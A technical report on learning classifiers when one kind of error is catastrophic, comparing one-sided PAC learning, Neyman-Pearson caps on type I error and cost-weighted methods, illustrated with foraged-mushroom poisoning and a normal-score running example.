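# Learning when only one kind of error is catastrophic

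## Two kinds of error and what it means to bound one of them

Binary classification sorts cases into two classes using a rule learned from examples. Most learning methods try to minimize the total number of mistakes, which treats all mistakes alike. That is a poor goal when one kind of mistake is irreparable and the other only wastes an opportunity. Learning theory and statistics offer several methods for such problems, some of which forbid the catastrophic mistake altogether, while others set a separate limit on how often it occurs. The guarantees these methods provide are easy to confuse, and much of the subject's difficulty lies in distinguishing them.

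Gathering wild mushrooms to eat involves a decision of this type. *Amanita Species Mushroom Poisonings*, by Brandecker, Hayman and colleagues, describes 39 suspected poisonings in northern California between November 2025 and March 2026, all in people who had eaten foraged mushrooms. Amatoxins, the toxins responsible, kill liver cells. Thirty-two patients recovered, three needed a liver transplant and four died. Some toxic species look very much like edible ones, so a forager has to risk either eating a toxic mushroom or throwing away a good one, which means losing part of a meal.

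In this report, class 0 contains dangerous cases and class 1 contains safe ones. A positive prediction means that the classifier declares a case safe and accepts it. Medicine usually uses the opposite convention, in which a positive test means disease and the more serious error is missing a sick patient, so results stated that way need their labels swapped to match this report.

### Rates of error

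Suppose a basket holds 1,000 mushrooms, 200 of them toxic, and a rule accepts 10 of the toxic ones and 400 of the 800 edible ones. The 10 toxic mushrooms it accepts are false positives, the catastrophic error, and the 400 edible mushrooms it rejects are false negatives, the tolerable error.

The type I error is the probability of a false positive given a dangerous case, here 10 out of 200, or 5%. The type II error is the probability of a false negative given a safe case, here 400 out of 800, or 50%. Both rates are conditional on the true class. The joint false positive rate is the probability that a random case is both dangerous and accepted, here 10 out of all 1,000 cases, or 1%. It equals the type I error times the share of dangerous cases, 0.05 × 0.2.

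The overall error rate is the sum of the two conditional error rates, each weighted by its class's share of the population. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, object that these weights may have little to do with what a user cares about. They don't reflect how much damage each kind of error does unless someone adds cost weights.

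### Learning a rule from a sample

A learner picks its rule from a hypothesis class, the set of classifiers it considers. In the simplest useful class, every case has a numerical score, and each hypothesis accepts the cases that score above some threshold t. Another standard class consists of conjunctions, rules such as "accept if attribute 1 is present and attribute 4 is absent". There are 3ⁿ conjunctions over n yes-or-no attributes, since each attribute may be required, forbidden or ignored.

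The theory normally assumes that the training examples are drawn independently from a fixed probability distribution, and that later cases come from the same distribution. Picking all the training mushrooms from a single patch would break the independence. Many of the Californian patients had previously gathered similar-looking mushrooms in other countries, so the mushrooms they found in California came from a different distribution.

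A problem is realizable if some hypothesis in the class labels every case correctly. For example, a threshold of 1.2 does so if all safe cases score above it and all dangerous ones below. The agnostic setting does not assume that such a hypothesis exists, and instead compares the learner with the best hypothesis in the class. If the best threshold errs on 8% of cases, the goal is an error rate of 8% plus a small margin. The version space is the set of hypotheses that agree with all labeled examples seen so far. If the highest-scoring dangerous example scores 0.9 and the lowest-scoring safe one scores 1.4, the version space contains the thresholds between those two numbers.

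The usual standard for success is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which comes from *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984). In the form given in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025), the user sets two small numbers, ε and δ. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, the learner must return a hypothesis that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of cases. This must hold for every distribution of cases and every true rule in the class.

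The numbers ε and δ allow for different kinds of failure. Kearns, Li and colleagues, in *Recent Results on Boolean Concept Learning*, give the example of a rule for recognizing lions. If very small lions exist but are so rare that none appeared in training, the rule may wrongly require a lion to be large. It will then fail on those few animals, and ε allows for that error. If by bad luck every lion in the sample came from a circus and could walk on two legs, the rule may require that too and fail on most lions. That error is too large for ε to allow, so δ limits how often such misleading samples may occur.

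If a class H is finite and realizable, a hypothesis in H that is wrong on more than ε of cases agrees with all m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ ≤ e^(−εm). The probability that at least one such hypothesis fits the sample is therefore at most |H|e^(−εm), where |H| is the number of hypotheses. This bound is at most δ when m is at least (ln |H| + ln(1/δ))/ε, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis that fits the sample is wrong on at most ε of cases. For conjunctions over ten attributes, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, about 1,400 examples are enough.

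There are infinitely many threshold rules, so counting them is useless. The VC dimension d (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) replaces the count. It is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Threshold rules have d = 1, because no threshold accepts the lower of two scores and rejects the higher. Rules that accept an interval of scores have d = 2, because no interval contains the outer two of three points and leaves out the middle one. A class is PAC learnable exactly when d is finite. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) gives the standard bounds for the realizable case. Up to constant factors, the learner needs at least (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples and at most (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a class is also agnostically learnable exactly when d is finite, though the goal there is an error within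 ε of the best in the class.

A classifier may also abstain, making no prediction on a case. Much of the literature on abstention calls this "rejecting" a case, but here rejecting a case means predicting that it is dangerous. A classifier's coverage is the probability that it makes a prediction. With the version space above, a cautious rule could accept scores above 1.4, reject scores up to 0.9 and abstain in between. If 70% of cases fall outside that gap, its coverage is 70%. In *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (2026), the classifier consists of two hypotheses, one for each class, and abstains when both include the case in their class.

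### Four guarantees that sound alike

The strongest guarantee is that no false positive ever occurs. In Valiant's version, which he called one-sided error learning, the learned rule "never says yes when it should not", though it may miss a small fraction of the safe cases. Every case the learned rule accepts, however rare, must be one the true rule also accepts. In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) similarly require classifiers that can abstain to have zero error "with certainty" on the cases they decide. Such certainty depends on the assumption that the true rule lies in the hypothesis class and the labels follow it.

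A weaker guarantee is that the joint false positive rate is at most ε. Kalai, Kanade and Mansour use this guarantee in *Reliable Agnostic Learning* because, in the agnostic setting, a finite sample can seldom show that a rule makes no false positives. Neyman–Pearson classification instead limits the type I error to a level α that the user chooses, then minimizes the type II error within that limit.

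Under the fourth guarantee, either cap holds only with probability 1 − δ over the training sample. Kalai and colleagues build this into their definition, and Tong and colleagues require that the type I error exceed α with probability at most δ. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, as many as one training run in twenty could produce a classifier that breaks the cap, and the guarantee does not limit by how much. Before the sample is drawn, the chance that a given dangerous case will be accepted could therefore be as high as 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05, or 9.75%. Because δ applies to training runs rather than individual cases, a classifier from an unlucky run breaks the cap for as long as it is used.

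### Joint and conditional rates

Suppose one case in 1,000 is dangerous. The joint false positive rate then cannot exceed 0.001, so a classifier can accept every dangerous case and still satisfy a bound of 0.01. An ordinary PAC guarantee with ε = 0.01 has the same weakness, because it bounds the overall error, of which the joint false positive rate is only a part.

To keep the type I error below α, the joint bound must be α times the share of dangerous cases. For α = 0.05 and a share of 0.001, the joint bound is 0.00005. In the calculation for conjunctions above, lowering ε from 0.01 to 0.00005 raises the sample from about 1,400 to about 280,000 examples. Only about 280 of those will be dangerous, and they provide nearly all the information about the type I error. A learner that can collect dangerous examples separately may run the same calculation on them alone, and 280 are then enough to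 cap the type I error at 5%. In the early PAC definition of Kearns and colleagues, the learner may likewise request examples of either class, and the error on each class has its own bound. Using the joint bound also requires knowing the share of dangerous cases. If the true share is smaller than the assumed one, the joint bound is too loose.

Multiplying the joint rate by the number of cases gives the expected number of catastrophes, which an insurer would want to know. But the joint rate changes with the share of dangerous cases, while the type I error stays the same as long as the distribution of cases within each class does not change.

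A cap on the type I error does not control the share of dangerous cases among those accepted. In the basket of mushrooms, that share was 10 out of 410, or 2.4%. If 900 of the 1,000 mushrooms had been toxic, the same rule would have accepted 45 toxic and 50 edible ones, so nearly half of the accepted mushrooms would have been toxic even though the type I error was still 5%. Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, stress that a small share of errors among the cases assigned to a class does not make the type I and type II errors small either.

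Rava and Gang also point out that a rule that can abstain may make few errors only because it makes few decisions. If a classifier decides only 10 of 1,000 dangerous cases and accepts 5 of those 10, it has accepted 0.5% of the dangerous cases but erred on half of those it decided. They therefore divide the errors in each true class by the number of cases decided in that class. Which figure matters depends on what happens to the undecided cases. If nobody ever accepts them, the 0.5% measures the harm, and the 50% is a warning about how far to trust the decisions.

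### A running example

Later sections return to one simple problem, which Tong and colleagues use as a simulation. Dangerous cases have scores drawn from N(0,1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and safe cases have scores drawn from N(2,1). The classifier accepts a case if its score exceeds t. The type I error is the fraction of dangerous cases that score above t, and the type II error is the fraction of safe cases that score below it. The last column assumes that one case in 1,000 is dangerous.

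| Threshold t | Type I error | Type II error | Dangerous cases accepted, per million cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 159 |
| 1.645 | 5.0% | 36.1% | 50 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 84.1% | 1.4 |

Raising the threshold t excludes more dangerous cases but also rejects more safe ones, and the number of safe cases rejected for each dangerous case excluded grows as t rises. Going from t = 1 to t = 1.645 removes about two thirds of the false positives and rejects another fifth of the safe cases. At t = 3 the classifier still accepts about one dangerous case in 740 and rejects five safe cases in six.

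Minimizing the overall error gives a very different threshold. If the two classes are equally common, the best threshold is 1. If one case in 1,000 is dangerous, the best threshold drops to about −2.45. The classifier then accepts 99.3% of the dangerous cases, but its overall error is 0.1%.

All these figures assume that the two curves are known, but in practice the threshold has to be chosen from data. Tong and colleagues generated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 cases each, with the classes equally common, and in each took the smallest threshold whose observed type I error was at most 5%. Because this threshold only just meets the limit in the sample, only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true type I error below 5%. Threshold calibration sets a higher threshold to reduce the probability of exceeding the limit to δ.

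### Rejecting everything

The normal curve has no upper end, so in this example every finite threshold lets some dangerous cases through. The only threshold rule without false positives is the one that rejects everything. That rule satisfies all four guarantees on any problem without using any data, but it is useless. El-Yaniv and Wiener make the same point about their zero-error requirement, which a learner can meet by abstaining on everything.

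A guarantee against the catastrophic error therefore needs a second condition on how much the classifier accepts. Valiant requires the learned rule to miss at most a small fraction of the safe cases. El-Yaniv and Wiener use a lower bound on coverage. In Neyman–Pearson classification, the standard is the smallest type II error possible under the cap, which is 36.1% in the running example at α = 0.05.

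Kalai and colleagues compare the learner with the best hypothesis in the class that has no false positives. The learner's joint false negative rate, the probability that a random case is both safe and rejected, may exceed that hypothesis's rate by at most ε. They note that such a hypothesis always exists if the class contains the rule that rejects everything. When that rule is the only one without false positives, the bound places no restriction on the learner's false negatives. *Reliable Learning of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* (2024) makes the related point that if no hypothesis in the class avoids false positives, the definition places essentially no requirement on false negatives. In the running example, for instance, a learner that rejected every case would meet Kalai and colleagues' definition, although a threshold of 3 would have accepted 16% of the safe cases at a type I error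 of 0.13%.

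## Weighting the catastrophic error versus capping it

Since every useful threshold in the running example lets some dangerous cases through, someone has to decide how to balance the two errors. Cost-sensitive classification counts each false positive as much as c false negatives, and the learner minimizes c × (false positives) + (false negatives). Neyman–Pearson classification instead caps the false positive rate at α. For a learner that knows the distributions exactly, weights and caps lead to the same family of rules, and every cap can be translated into a weight. But the translation depends on facts about the population that users rarely know, and it can fail for classifiers trained on data.

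### The threshold that a weight implies

Suppose a case is safe with probability p, given everything the classifier can observe about it. Accepting it has an expected loss of c(1 − p), and rejecting it has an expected loss of p. Accepting therefore has the lower expected loss when p > c/(c + 1). This threshold is 50% when c = 1 and 99% when c = 99.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this threshold in a more general form that also allows correct decisions to have losses. The weight c is how much worse it is to accept a dangerous case than to reject it, divided by how much worse it is to reject a safe case than to accept it. If a bank loses 5 units on a loan that defaults and earns 1 unit on a loan that the customer repays, then c = 5, and the bank should lend only when the probability of repayment exceeds 5/6, even though it will turn away many people who would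 probably have repaid.

The same rule can be written using the likelihood ratio L(x) = f₁(x)/f₀(x), where f₁ and f₀ are the probability densities of safe and dangerous cases. If π₁ and π₀ are the population shares of safe and dangerous cases, then by Bayes' rule p > c/(c + 1) is equivalent to L(x) > cπ₀/π₁. In the running example, L(x) = e^(2x − 2), so the cost-minimizing threshold is t = 1 + ½ ln(cπ₀/π₁).

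### The best rule under a cap

The best rule under a cap comes from Neyman and Pearson (1933), *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. To apply their result on hypothesis tests here, we take the hypothesis to be that the case is dangerous, so accepting the case means rejecting the hypothesis. By their lemma, among all rules with type I error at most α, the type II error is smallest for the rule that accepts exactly the cases with L(x) > k, with k chosen so that the type I error equals α.

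Accepting cases in some range of scores uses part of the type I error allowed by the cap and gains some safe cases. L is the safe probability gained per unit of dangerous probability accepted. To prove the lemma, consider any other rule that respects the cap. It must leave out some cases with L above k, add some with L below k, or both. It cannot add more dangerous probability than it leaves out, because the lemma's rule already reaches the cap. Each unit of dangerous probability it leaves out came with more than k units of safe probability, and each unit it adds brings fewer than k. The other rule therefore accepts fewer safe cases. Neyman and Pearson's first worked example tests a normal mean with a cut-off of 1.6449 standard errors, which for a single observation gives the threshold of 1.645 in the running example.

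If many cases share the same value of L, there may be no k that uses up the allowance exactly. Suppose a forager can judge mushrooms only by color:

| Color | Share of toxic mushrooms | Share of edible mushrooms | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown | 2% | 50% | 25 |
| Mottled | 8% | 30% | 3.75 |
| White | 90% | 20% | 0.22 |

With α = 5%, accepting only brown mushrooms keeps the type I error 3 percentage points below the limit, while accepting the mottled ones too would raise it to 10%. *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* (Rigollet and Tong, 2011) states the full lemma, which resolves this by randomizing. Accepting each mottled mushroom with probability 3/8 brings the type I error to exactly 5% and lowers the type II error from 50% to 38.75%. A forager who won't randomize can accept only the brown ones. In the running example scores are continuous,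 so ties have probability zero and randomization is unnecessary.

### Translating a cap into a weight

The method of Lagrange multipliers replaces the capped problem with the unconstrained problem of minimizing (type II error) + λ × (type I error − α) for a suitable λ ≥ 0. The weighted objective is the expected loss per case, cπ₀ × (type I error) + π₁ × (type II error). Dividing it by π₁ gives the first expression, up to an additive constant, if λ = cπ₀/π₁. The weight that matches a cap is therefore c = λπ₁/π₀, where λ is the k in the lemma.

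For α = 0.05 in the running example, λ = e^(2 × 1.645 − 2) ≈ 3.63. With equally common classes, capping the type I error at 5% gives the same classifier as weighting a false positive 3.63 times as heavily as a false negative, and that classifier accepts cases that are at least 78% likely to be safe. The multiplier λ is also the rate at which the type II error falls as the cap rises, so raising the cap from 5% to 5.1% would lower the type II error by about 0.36 percentage points.

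To find this weight, a user must know the class proportions and the likelihood ratio at the threshold. If a better measurement moves the safe scores from N(2,1) to N(4,1), the capped threshold stays at 1.645, because it depends only on the dangerous scores, but the matching weight falls from 3.63 to 0.24. In *Neyman-Pearson and equal opportunity*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2023) make the general point that the two approaches are equivalent at the population level, but a user who knows the bound on the type I error still does not know the costs.

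The next table gives the matching weights for stricter caps in the original example.

| Cap α | Threshold | Type II error | Weight, equal classes | Weight, one dangerous case in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.645 | 36.1% | 3.6 | 3,600 |
| 1% | 2.326 | 62.8% | 14 | 14,000 |
| 0.1% | 3.090 | 86.2% | 65 | 65,000 |
| 0.0001% | 4.753 | 99.7% | 1,800 | 1.8 million |

As α tends to 0, the threshold t increases without limit. So does L(t) = e^(2t − 2), and therefore the weight. This happens because some dangerous cases score above any threshold, however high. If dangerous scores were instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, and safe ones evenly between 0.5 and 2.5, the likelihood ratio would be 0.5 where they overlap. With equal classes, any weight above 0.5 would then eliminate false positives, but would also reject a quarter of the safe cases.

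No finite weight can express the judgment that no number of safe cases is worth one catastrophe. With c = 1,000, accepting 1,001 more safe cases justifies accepting one more dangerous one. Kalai and colleagues describe the limiting case, an infinite loss for each false positive, as a classical way to define a classifier that makes none. In the running example, only the rule that rejects everything has a finite loss under this definition. A cap above zero doesn't express the judgment either, because it permits some catastrophes and doesn't reward the learner for having fewer than the cap allows.

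### When dangerous cases become rarer

Suppose the user chose c = 3.63 when the classes were equally common, and dangerous cases then become ten times rarer than safe ones. If c stays the same, the cost-minimizing threshold falls from 1.645 to about 0.49. The type I error rises from 5% to 31%, and the type II error falls from 36% to about 7%. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) reports a version of this calculation with equal costs. When safe cases became twice as common as dangerous ones, the type I error of the best rule rose from 0.159 to 0.257. The capped rule did not change, because neither the cap nor the type II error depends on the class proportions.

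The threshold falls because of the weight given to the catastrophic error. Among 100 dangerous and 1,000 safe cases, the old threshold accepts 5 dangerous cases and rejects 361 safe ones, while the new one accepts 31 and rejects 66. Accepting 26 more dangerous cases counts as much as rejecting 94 safe ones, and in return the classifier accepts 295 more safe cases. But the classifier now accepts more dangerous cases even though they have become rarer, about 28,000 per million cases compared with 25,000 when the classes were equal.

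If both errors have real monetary costs and the aim is to minimize the expected total, this is the right response. A bank whose customers become more reliable should lend more freely, since its losses and profits are in the same currency. But suppose the dangerous cases are patients with malignant tumors, and accepting a case means sending the patient home. The weighted rule would send home 31% of these patients instead of 5%, only because more healthy people came to be tested. If the clinic owes each patient with a tumor a certain chance of detection, that chance shouldn't depend on how many healthy people are tested.

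The threshold also shouldn't follow the class proportions because the data may misstate them. For example, censors remove many posts about strikes from Sina Weibo, a Chinese microblogging platform. Xia and colleagues classified Weibo posts by whether they were about strikes, treating a missed strike post as the more serious error. Five ordinary classifiers missed between 67% and 100% of the strike posts. Versions of the same methods that capped this error rate at 20% missed between 15% and 20%.

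A user can also weight the two conditional error rates instead of the numbers of errors. The threshold on L is then the ratio of the weights and doesn't depend on the class proportions. But that ratio is no longer the number of false negatives considered as bad as one false positive, and the user still has to know L to find the ratio that matches a given cap.

### Where the match fails for trained classifiers

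The correspondence above relies on the learner being free to choose any rule, including randomized ones. Suppose that only three classifiers are available and the classes are equally common. Classifier A has a type I error of 1% and a type II error of 60%, B has 5% and 50%, and C has 10% and 10%. If type I error is capped at 5%, B is best. If type I error is instead given a weight c, B beats A only when c is below 2.5 and beats C only when c is above 8, so no weight selects B. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) shows that this can happen whenever the problem is not convex, as is usual in deep learning. Fixed weights reach only the points of the trade-off curve that lie on its convex envelope, which is the curve with straight lines drawn across its dents. Randomizing between A and C would reach a point on the line between them, with a type I error of 5% and a type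 II error of 38%.

Convex loss functions remove the dents but create a different mismatch. Minimizing the number of mistakes is computationally hard, so most learners minimize a convex surrogate, which also depends on how confidently the classifier errs. In Rigollet and Tong's setting, a classifier gives each case a score h between −1 and 1 and accepts it if h is positive. The hinge loss is 1 + h for a dangerous case and 1 − h for a safe one. Every accepted dangerous case has a loss of at least 1, so capping the average surrogate loss of dangerous cases also caps the type I error, but usually at a stricter level.

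In the running example, if the learner may use any such h, the best scores are all −1 or 1. Each false positive then has a loss of 2, so a surrogate cap of 5% holds the true type I error to 2.5%. This raises the threshold to 1.96, the type II error to 48%, and the matching weight from 3.6 to 6.8. Under the exponential loss, which is e^h for a dangerous case, even one rejected with full confidence has a loss of 0.37, so no classifier with scores in this range can meet a surrogate cap of 5%. A surrogate cap still has a matching weight, because the problem is convex, but the weight multiplies surrogate losses instead of mistakes. If the scores must also be linear in the features, a few dangerous cases far on the wrong side can move the boundary more than many close to it, and the formula c/(c + 1) then no longer gives the boundary.

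Finding a suitable weight by trial and error can take many training runs. Ramirez and colleagues describe a neural network in which at least half of the parameters had to be zero, and reaching that target by adjusting a penalty took seven full runs. They recommend methods that adjust the weight during training, raising it while the model breaks the limit and lowering it when the model is within the limit. They concede that a model may meet a limit on its training data and still break it on new data.

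### Resampling and reweighting

Many practitioners weight errors by changing the training data instead of writing down a cost. Most standard learners try to minimize mistakes, which amounts to accepting a case when its probability of being safe, p, exceeds ½. Elkan proves that multiplying the number of dangerous examples by c moves this threshold to c/(c + 1). This works because it divides every case's odds of being safe, p/(1 − p), by c, so the new odds exceed 1 exactly when the old odds exceeded c. Giving each dangerous example a weight of c has the same effect. Li, Tong and Li (2020), in *Bridging Cost-sensitive and Neyman-Pearson Paradigms for Asymmetric Binary Classification*, note that in three widely used statistical routines, an integer weight w is equivalent to entering each dangerous example w times.

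In *Imbalanced classification*, Feng, Zhou and Tong (2020) review the main ways to resample. Undersampling deletes examples of the common class, which wastes data. With 500 examples of each class and c = 3.63, a learner would keep only about 138 of the safe ones. Oversampling duplicates examples of the rare class, which lengthens training and can cause overfitting, since copying ten dangerous examples a thousand times adds no new information. SMOTE creates artificial examples between a rare example and one of its nearest neighbors in the same class, assuming that any case between two dangerous ones is also dangerous.

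Practitioners often resample until the classes are equal in size. This is equivalent to setting c = π₁/π₀, a choice Feng and colleagues mention for users who cannot say how much worse one error is than the other. In the running example, it puts the threshold at 1 and the type I error at 15.9%, whatever the class proportions. If one case in 1,000 is dangerous, this choice gives one false positive the same weight as 999 false negatives, a ratio based only on the class proportions and not on how harmful the errors are.

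Elkan advises against resampling for Bayesian classifiers and decision trees, because it has little effect on how they learn. He recommends training on the original data and then adjusting the threshold on the estimated probabilities. Those estimates can be poor. Naive Bayes classifiers, for example, tend to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1 but often rank cases correctly, so he suggests choosing their threshold by experiment.

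*Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) lists several easy options for a learner that should make almost no false positives, including weighting dangerous examples heavily, discarding some safe ones, or accepting only the cases about which the classifier is most confident. Kalai and colleagues prove a bound on false positives in a similar way, by relabeling some safe examples as dangerous at random.

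Users who want to cap the type I error often try many weights and keep the smallest one whose observed type I error is within the cap. Li and colleagues tested this procedure with a cap of 10%, 1,000 training examples and 25 candidate weights, repeating it 200 times for each of twelve combinations of learning method and data distribution. In nine of the twelve, the true type I error exceeded 10% in 19.5% to 82.5% of the runs. Threshold calibration addresses this problem.

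### Prices and duties

Neyman and Pearson compared the two errors to convicting an innocent man and acquitting a guilty one. They wrote that which is worse depends on the punishment, the danger to the community and current ethical views, and they left the investigator to decide the balance. Advocates of caps argue that investigators often cannot say how much weight an error should get. Li and colleagues call it "ethically impossible" to assign a weight to telling a cancer patient that they are healthy, and Feng and colleagues describe assigning such weights as sometimes immoral. Fan and colleagues add that policy can guide the choice of a cap. For example, a regulator can limit how often a bank approves loans that will default, while letting the bank pursue its own aims within that limit.

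A cap is also easier to enforce. As Ramirez and colleagues point out, a model either meets a stated limit or doesn't, and relaxing the limit visibly changes the problem. Lowering a weight relaxes the requirement just as much but looks like routine tuning.

A defender of weights can reply that a cap also implies a weight. Someone who caps the type I error at 5% when one case in 1,000 is dangerous acts as if a false positive were as bad as about 3,600 false negatives, whether or not they would endorse that figure. The cap can also be badly matched to the problem. In the example above, tightening it from 1% to 0.1% means rejecting another 23% of the safe cases to exclude another 0.9% of the dangerous ones. With the better measurement, where safe scores come from N(4,1), a cap of 5% is too lax. Lowering the type I error to 2.3% would mean rejecting only another 1.4% of the safe cases, but a learner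 that minimizes the type II error under the cap won't do this.

Applying the same cap across an organization can also reject more safe cases than necessary. Suppose two clinics see equal numbers of dangerous and safe cases, one using the original measurement and the other using the better one. If both cap their type I error at 5%, they reject 18.5% of the safe cases on average. If the clinic with the better measurement lowers its type I error to 2.3% and the other raises its own to 7.7%, they accept the same total number of dangerous cases but reject only 15.3% of the safe ones. The second arrangement is better if only totals matter, but it raises the chance of accepting a dangerous case at the clinic with the original measurement from 5% to 7.7%. If the limit is a duty owed to each patient, better results for patients at the other clinic don't make up for that increase.

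A cap may also be impossible to meet, for example if the hypothesis class contains no sufficiently cautious rule, or if the user insists on accepting a minimum share of safe cases. A weighted learner always returns a classifier, but this is a doubtful advantage when the error is irreparable, because the classifier may be the least bad of several that nobody should use. With a cap, the user finds out before deployment that no available rule meets the requirement.

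## Accepting only what clean safe examples force to be safe

One-sided PAC learning permits no catastrophes, whereas a cap on the type I error still permits some. The problem is assumed to be realizable, and the learner receives m safe examples drawn independently from the distribution of safe cases. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must return a rule that makes no false positives and has a type II error of at most ε. The learner needs no dangerous examples, which are often scarce or hard to collect.

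### The closure algorithm

The closure algorithm collects safe examples, finds every hypothesis that accepts all of them, and accepts a new case only if all of those hypotheses accept it. The cases it accepts form the closure of the examples.

Suppose the rules are conjunctions over five yes-or-no attributes and the safe examples are 11010 and 10011, where 1 means an attribute is present. A conjunction that accepts both may require attributes 1 and 4 and forbid attribute 3, but it must ignore attributes 2 and 5. The closure is the conjunction that imposes all three conditions. It accepts the two examples and two new cases, 11011 and 10010.

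The algorithm makes no false positives. The true rule accepts every safe example, so it is one of the hypotheses that the algorithm intersects. The true rule therefore accepts every case in the intersection, which means that all those cases are safe.

This proof assumes only that the true rule is in the hypothesis class and that every training example really is safe. It doesn't depend on how many examples there are or how the learner obtained them. Even a closure built from three mushrooms picked in one patch has no false positives. Random sampling matters only for the other part of the guarantee, which limits how many safe cases the rule rejects.

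A rule guaranteed to make no false positives can accept only cases in the closure. For any case outside the closure, some hypothesis that could be the true rule accepts all the examples but rejects that case.

### How many examples rectangles need

Suppose a mushroom is edible exactly when its cap width and stem length both lie within certain limits. The safe cases then fill a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes, and the closure is the smallest such rectangle that contains the examples. It lies inside the true rectangle and may miss a strip along each of the four sides.

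To bound the border, mark off a strip along each side of the true rectangle that contains a fraction ε/4 of the safe cases. If at least one example falls in each strip, every safe case that the learned rectangle misses lies in one of the strips, so the type II error is at most ε. All m examples miss a given strip with probability (1 − ε/4)ᵐ ≤ e^(−εm/4). The probability that they miss at least one of the four strips is therefore at most 4e^(−εm/4), which is at most δ when

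m ≥ (4/ε) ln(4/δ).

For ε = δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 80 × ln 80 ≈ 350.6, so 351 safe examples are enough. With n measurements there are 2n sides, and the same argument gives (2n/ε) ln(2n/δ), or 2,397 examples for ten measurements.

Rectangles and conjunctions are intersection-closed, meaning that the intersection of any two hypotheses in the class is also in the class. Hanneke (2015) proved in *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* that, for these classes, the closure algorithm trained on m examples has an error rate of at most (21d + 16 ln(3/δ))/m with probability at least 1 − δ, where d is the VC dimension. If all the examples are safe, this error rate is the type II error.

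The best general bound for learners that merely fit their data contains an extra factor of about log(m/d). Hanneke removes it by using the fact that the closure can only grow as new examples eliminate hypotheses, so the set of safe cases that the algorithm wrongly rejects can only shrink. After half the examples, this set has probability of order d/m, up to the term for δ, so a number of later examples proportional to d should fall inside it. Those examples are a fresh random sample from the set, and applying the general bound to them limits how much of it remains at the end. The logarithm is now of a multiple of d divided by d, which is a constant. The argument can fail for an ordinary learner that fits its data, because such a learner may make new mistakes while correcting old ones.

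Hanneke's bound matches, up to a constant factor, the lower bound for learners that may make both kinds of error. So for intersection-closed classes, forbidding false positives increases the number of examples needed by at most a constant factor. Takimoto and Maruoka (1993), in *On the sample complexity of consistent learning with one-sided error*, had already obtained a bound of this order for rectangles. But the constants are large. With ε = δ = 0.05, Hanneke's formula gives about 3,000 examples for rectangles in the plane (d = 4), while the argument with strips gives 351. His formula gives the smaller number only when each example has more than about 33 million measurements.

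Adding dangerous examples wouldn't improve the result for these classes. The closure of the safe examples already excludes every dangerous case, so it would still be the smallest hypothesis that fits the data.

### Where the closure accepts almost nothing

For other classes, a learner that sees only safe examples may be unable to accept any new case. Suppose the domain is infinite and at most one case is dangerous, but the learner doesn't know which. The class contains the rule that accepts everything and, for each case, the rule that rejects only that case. Its VC dimension is 1, because no rule rejects two cases. But for any case outside the examples, the rule that rejects only that case is consistent with all the examples, so the closure contains only the examples.

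If there were a million equally common safe cases, the closure would need about three million examples to cover 95% of them. If the safe cases are spread continuously, the closure will reject practically every new case, no matter how much data the learner collects. No algorithm can accept more without risking a false positive, but a single dangerous example would identify the true rule.

The same thing happens with linear rules on two measurements, which accept all cases on one side of a straight line. Their VC dimension is only 3. The closure of a set of safe examples is its convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains them. If the safe cases lie on a circle, the hull of any sample contains no other points of the circle.

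Both failures follow from a general criterion. A class is learnable from safe examples alone exactly when the class of all finite intersections of its hypotheses has finite VC dimension. Intersections of half-planes include polygons with any number of corners. These polygons can pick out any subset of points on a circle, so the class of intersections has infinite VC dimension.

*What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent description of the VC dimension of the intersections. It is the largest k for which some k cases are all accepted by one hypothesis and, for each case, another hypothesis rejects that case and accepts the rest. If intersections can label k cases in every possible way, then for each case some intersection leaves out only that one, and it must involve a hypothesis that rejects that case and accepts the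 others. Conversely, intersecting such hypotheses produces every labeling. Every unlearnable class therefore contains arbitrarily large copies of the problem with one unknown dangerous case.

Natarajan (1987) characterized the classes that are learnable without false positives when the learner must return a member of its class. Gereb-Graus (1989), Shvaytser (1990) and Kivinen (1995) treated learners that may return any rule and bounded the number of examples they need. The same criterion applies to such learners if they may make a few false positives, as long as their overall error stays below ε. Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025), in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, write that people mostly see these results as negative, because they rule out learning even linear rules in the plane.

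### Asking about chosen cases

In Valiant's original model, the learner received safe examples and could also make membership queries, which ask whether a case of its choice is safe. A forager could make such a query by sending a specimen to a laboratory. Valiant described each case by n yes-or-no attributes and required the number of examples and queries to be polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/δ. Without that limit, a learner could ask about all 2ⁿ cases.

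Hanneke and colleagues determined which classes are learnable in this model. Given a set of safe examples, the learner needs a plan of questions, where each question may depend on earlier answers. Whatever the answers are, every hypothesis consistent with them must accept all the examples. The answers are then enough to show that the examples are safe, so the examples add no further information. A class is learnable exactly when such a plan, with a number of questions polynomial in n, exists for every set of examples that some hypothesis accepts.

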